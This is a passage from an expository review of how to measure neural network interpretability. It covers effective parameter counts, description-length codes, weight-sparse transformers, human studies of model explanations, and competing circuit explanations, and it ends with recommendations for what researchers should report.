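- It is well defined only at a minimum of the loss, which real training may not reach.
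- It counts only exact freedom, although a researcher would also want to ignore changes that hardly matter.

They replace the training loss with the difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, which solves the first two problems. For the third, they measure $\lambda$ at a chosen tolerance instead of letting the tolerance shrink to zero. They call twice this value of $\lambda$ the effective parameter count. How to choose the tolerance remains an open question.

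The analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues also explains how low-dimensional activations can shorten a description. If the activations entering a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix lie in exactly eight dimensions, then at most 8 × 4,096, or 32,768, of its 16.8 million degrees of freedom affect the output on that data. They describe two other ways that parameters can be free to change without affecting the output. One arises when later layers respond to only a few directions. The other, which rank does not measure, arises when several ReLU units always switch on for the same inputs and so perform only one nonlinear operation between them.

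The lookup table built earlier from two rank-one matrices gives 1,024 answers. For any first-layer weights close to the designed ones, exactly one set of 1,024 output weights reproduces all of those answers. The first layer can therefore vary as long as the output weights compensate, and the effective parameter count over all the inputs is 1,024. This count indicates the network's size far better than its rank of one does. But it reflects how many numbers have to be right, regardless of whether they follow a pattern, so it is also 1,024 if every answer is 1.

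The ordinary local learning coefficient also describes a whole network over all of its data. Braun and colleagues contrast this with their components, which a researcher can remove on some inputs but not on others. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) narrows the measure to one part of a network on a chosen dataset. Tracking this refined coefficient through training revealed how attention heads specialized and pointed to a previously unknown circuit for predicting common sequences of tokens. Other interpretability methods then supported the evidence for this circuit.

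The coefficient can therefore help researchers decide where to look, but its link to human understanding still rests mostly on argument. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a network is easier to interpret once its redundant parameters are removed. In support, they show that for two of the three sources of redundancy, each degree of freedom lets them remove at least one interaction between units.

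### Codes matched to human difficulty

Urdshals and colleagues use a code that gives short descriptions to functions that occupy a large volume of weight settings. These functions are simple for that type of network, but people may find other functions simpler. To avoid this problem, Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that gives longer descriptions to things people find harder to understand.

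Code lengths only have to rank networks in the same order as the time people need to understand them. Suppose people need two, five and nine minutes to understand three versions of the same network. A code that gives these versions 100, 101 and 5,000 bits respectively qualifies, but it would not if it gave the nine-minute version the fewest bits.

Gauderis and colleagues rely on prior beliefs about what people find difficult to choose such a code. They suggest that readers who doubt explanatory optimism can treat the code as a hope rather than a belief, because a poor choice only makes the compression less efficient. This defense does not show that shorter descriptions are easier to understand. They also note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so are poor models of people. They point to recent work on observers with limited computing power as a possible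 remedy.

### Sparse weights and rules that hold on new text

Weight sparsity is a more concrete property, since measuring it only requires counting the nonzero weights. It is almost unrelated to rank. Of the matrices compared earlier, the identity has full rank but is mostly zeros, while the matrix of ones has rank one and no zeros. Unlike rank, sparsity depends on the axes, which could be an advantage because a person traces connections between individual units.

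In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether single weights in sparse networks have describable roles. They studied a model trained on Python code, with about 99 percent of its weights fixed at zero, and a model trained on simple stories, with about 98 percent at zero. They compared these with a dense model that has the same architecture as the story model, and with Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

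The researchers set each sampled weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. From those places, a language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, the researchers kept the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0004. With a good rule, the loss might rise by only 0.00004 in the first test and by 0.00036 in the second. The rule then accounts for 90 percent of the effect and its opposite for 10 percent, which gives a score of 0.9. A rule needed a score of at least 0.75 to pass.

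A rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything, so the researchers rejected rules that covered more than half of the text. This limit also gives a null control, because a random rule can't be expected to score above 0.5. For example, a rule that applies to a random 40 percent of positions recovers about 40 percent of the effect and scores about 0.4.

They then scored the best rule on text that the language model had not seen. The strictest test used ten separate samples. A weight passed only if its average score reached the threshold and clearly exceeded a "not interpretable" baseline, allowing for variation between samples.

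| Model | Passed on original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The new text was necessary because a researcher using only the original text might have called 12 percent of Pythia's weights interpretable, but almost none of the rules for those weights held up on the new text.

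The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture, and the share of interpretable weights was about six times as large in the sparse one. This may be partly because few single weights in a dense model have a large effect, which makes their roles hard to measure. The result is therefore evidence that single weights are poor units for explaining dense models. The rank-one subcomponents with recognizable themes suggest that other units may work better.

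Whether a weight counts as interpretable also depends on what the rules can refer to. One weight in the code model helps determine whether a quotation mark closes a string. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the previous eight tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that the pass rate varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the four models always ranked in the same order.

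The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the new text came from the same source as the old. The test is still more demanding than counting directions or nonzero weights, because each description had to yield predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

### Can people predict what a model will do?

The rules for sparse weights came from a language model, and a program checked them. Researchers often use a second language model to grade such descriptions. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that this replaces one black box with another, and that the results depend on the prompt and the dataset. Their alternative takes candidate tokens directly from a feature's weights and keeps only those that activate the feature when the model runs. It matched or outperformed existing methods on features that respond to particular tokens,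 but it can't describe features that depend on context. The researchers still used a language model as the judge, so the comparison provides little evidence about what people understand.

For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the time limit. Participants saw rules that they were told described a machine learning system's recommendations of recipes or medicines for aliens. The experiments used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether one was right, or decide whether changing one observation would change whether it was right.

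The researchers varied one or two properties of the rules at a time. The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers only.

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more newly defined concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
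| Naming the new concepts separately | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |

A new concept therefore slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines did. Concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in both settings. Length had a significant effect in only one setting, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Naming a concept once and then referring to it slowed people down, although the researchers had expected it to help. They suggest that the named version may have been harder to scan.

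These times are a problem for any measure that counts all parts of an explanation equally. A low-rank mechanism may have only a few directions, but each one without a familiar name is a new concept a person has to learn. A code matched to human difficulty would need data like these times. However, none of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy first. The rules about aliens are also much simpler than the mechanisms inside a language model.

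In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants predicted apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Both models computed a single weighted sum, so both had rank one, and they gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments in the study.

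The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for 12 new apartments, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same pattern. So people were best at predicting one fully visible rank-one model and worst at predicting another, although the two models behaved almost identically. The models differed in the number of inputs a person had to keep track of.

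Being able to predict the model did not make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear two-feature model followed its advice no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box, although following it would have improved their estimates. Another apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

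Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's output while making them less likely to notice its mistakes, so researchers should test the two abilities separately.

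### Interventions and rival explanations

A person could learn to predict a network's outputs without knowing how it produces them. Interventions test the mechanism itself. For example, a small network might compute "exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1". One possible explanation is that it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and that a certain unit stores the result of the first check. A researcher can test this by copying the unit's activation from a run on the inputs 0 and 0 into a run on 1 and 0. If the explanation is right, the output should change from 1 to 0.

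Many explanations can pass such tests at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on this task. None of its weight matrices can have a rank above 3, and the network was small enough for the researchers to list every part of it that might perform the task alone.

They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement each one. Each algorithm had placements that passed every intervention test, 159 in total. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they assign different roles to the same units or the same role to different units.

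As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They also question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation that is completely different from the simplest one. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a reason for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

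An explanation that lets someone predict and control a network may be good enough even if it isn't unique. This standard is reasonable when the goal is a particular edit that the researcher can check. It is less convincing when the explanation has to cover untested situations, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree there. The logic task has only four combinations of inputs, so it allows few tests to distinguish competing explanations. Larger networks allow more, but Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that they also have many more competing explanations.

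### What to report alongside effective rank

An effective rank is hard to interpret without the matrix, formula and dataset used to compute it. Researchers should also report how the network's behaviour changes when the weak directions are removed, both on data similar to that used to find those directions and on data that differs from it. Simplified copies of small networks have failed on the second kind of data. A random network of the same shape is a useful comparison, since its rank may be low too.

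A researcher who calls the mechanism simple should report a description length, the accuracy of that description and the code used. The report should state any prior information the code relies on, such as a base model or a learned dictionary, and cover the biases and nonlinear units as well as the matrices. If the claim is instead that the function is simple, the researcher should state the function and how often the network departs from it. In very small networks, a compact proof can provide a guarantee.

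Before claiming to understand the mechanism, the researcher should write down predictions and then run the network to test them. These should include which outputs an intervention will change and which it will leave unchanged. Ideally, people who did not develop the explanation should use it to make predictions on new inputs. Their score should be compared with what someone could achieve without the explanation. If the network answers "yes" 90 percent of the time, always guessing "yes" scores 90 percent, so a score of 95 percent is only halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. A second group could receive an explanation of a different mechanism, to check whether the content of the explanation improves predictions.

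The researcher should also look for at least one rival explanation that fits the same evidence. If both explanations pass testing, the most useful next experiment uses an input or intervention for which they predict different results.
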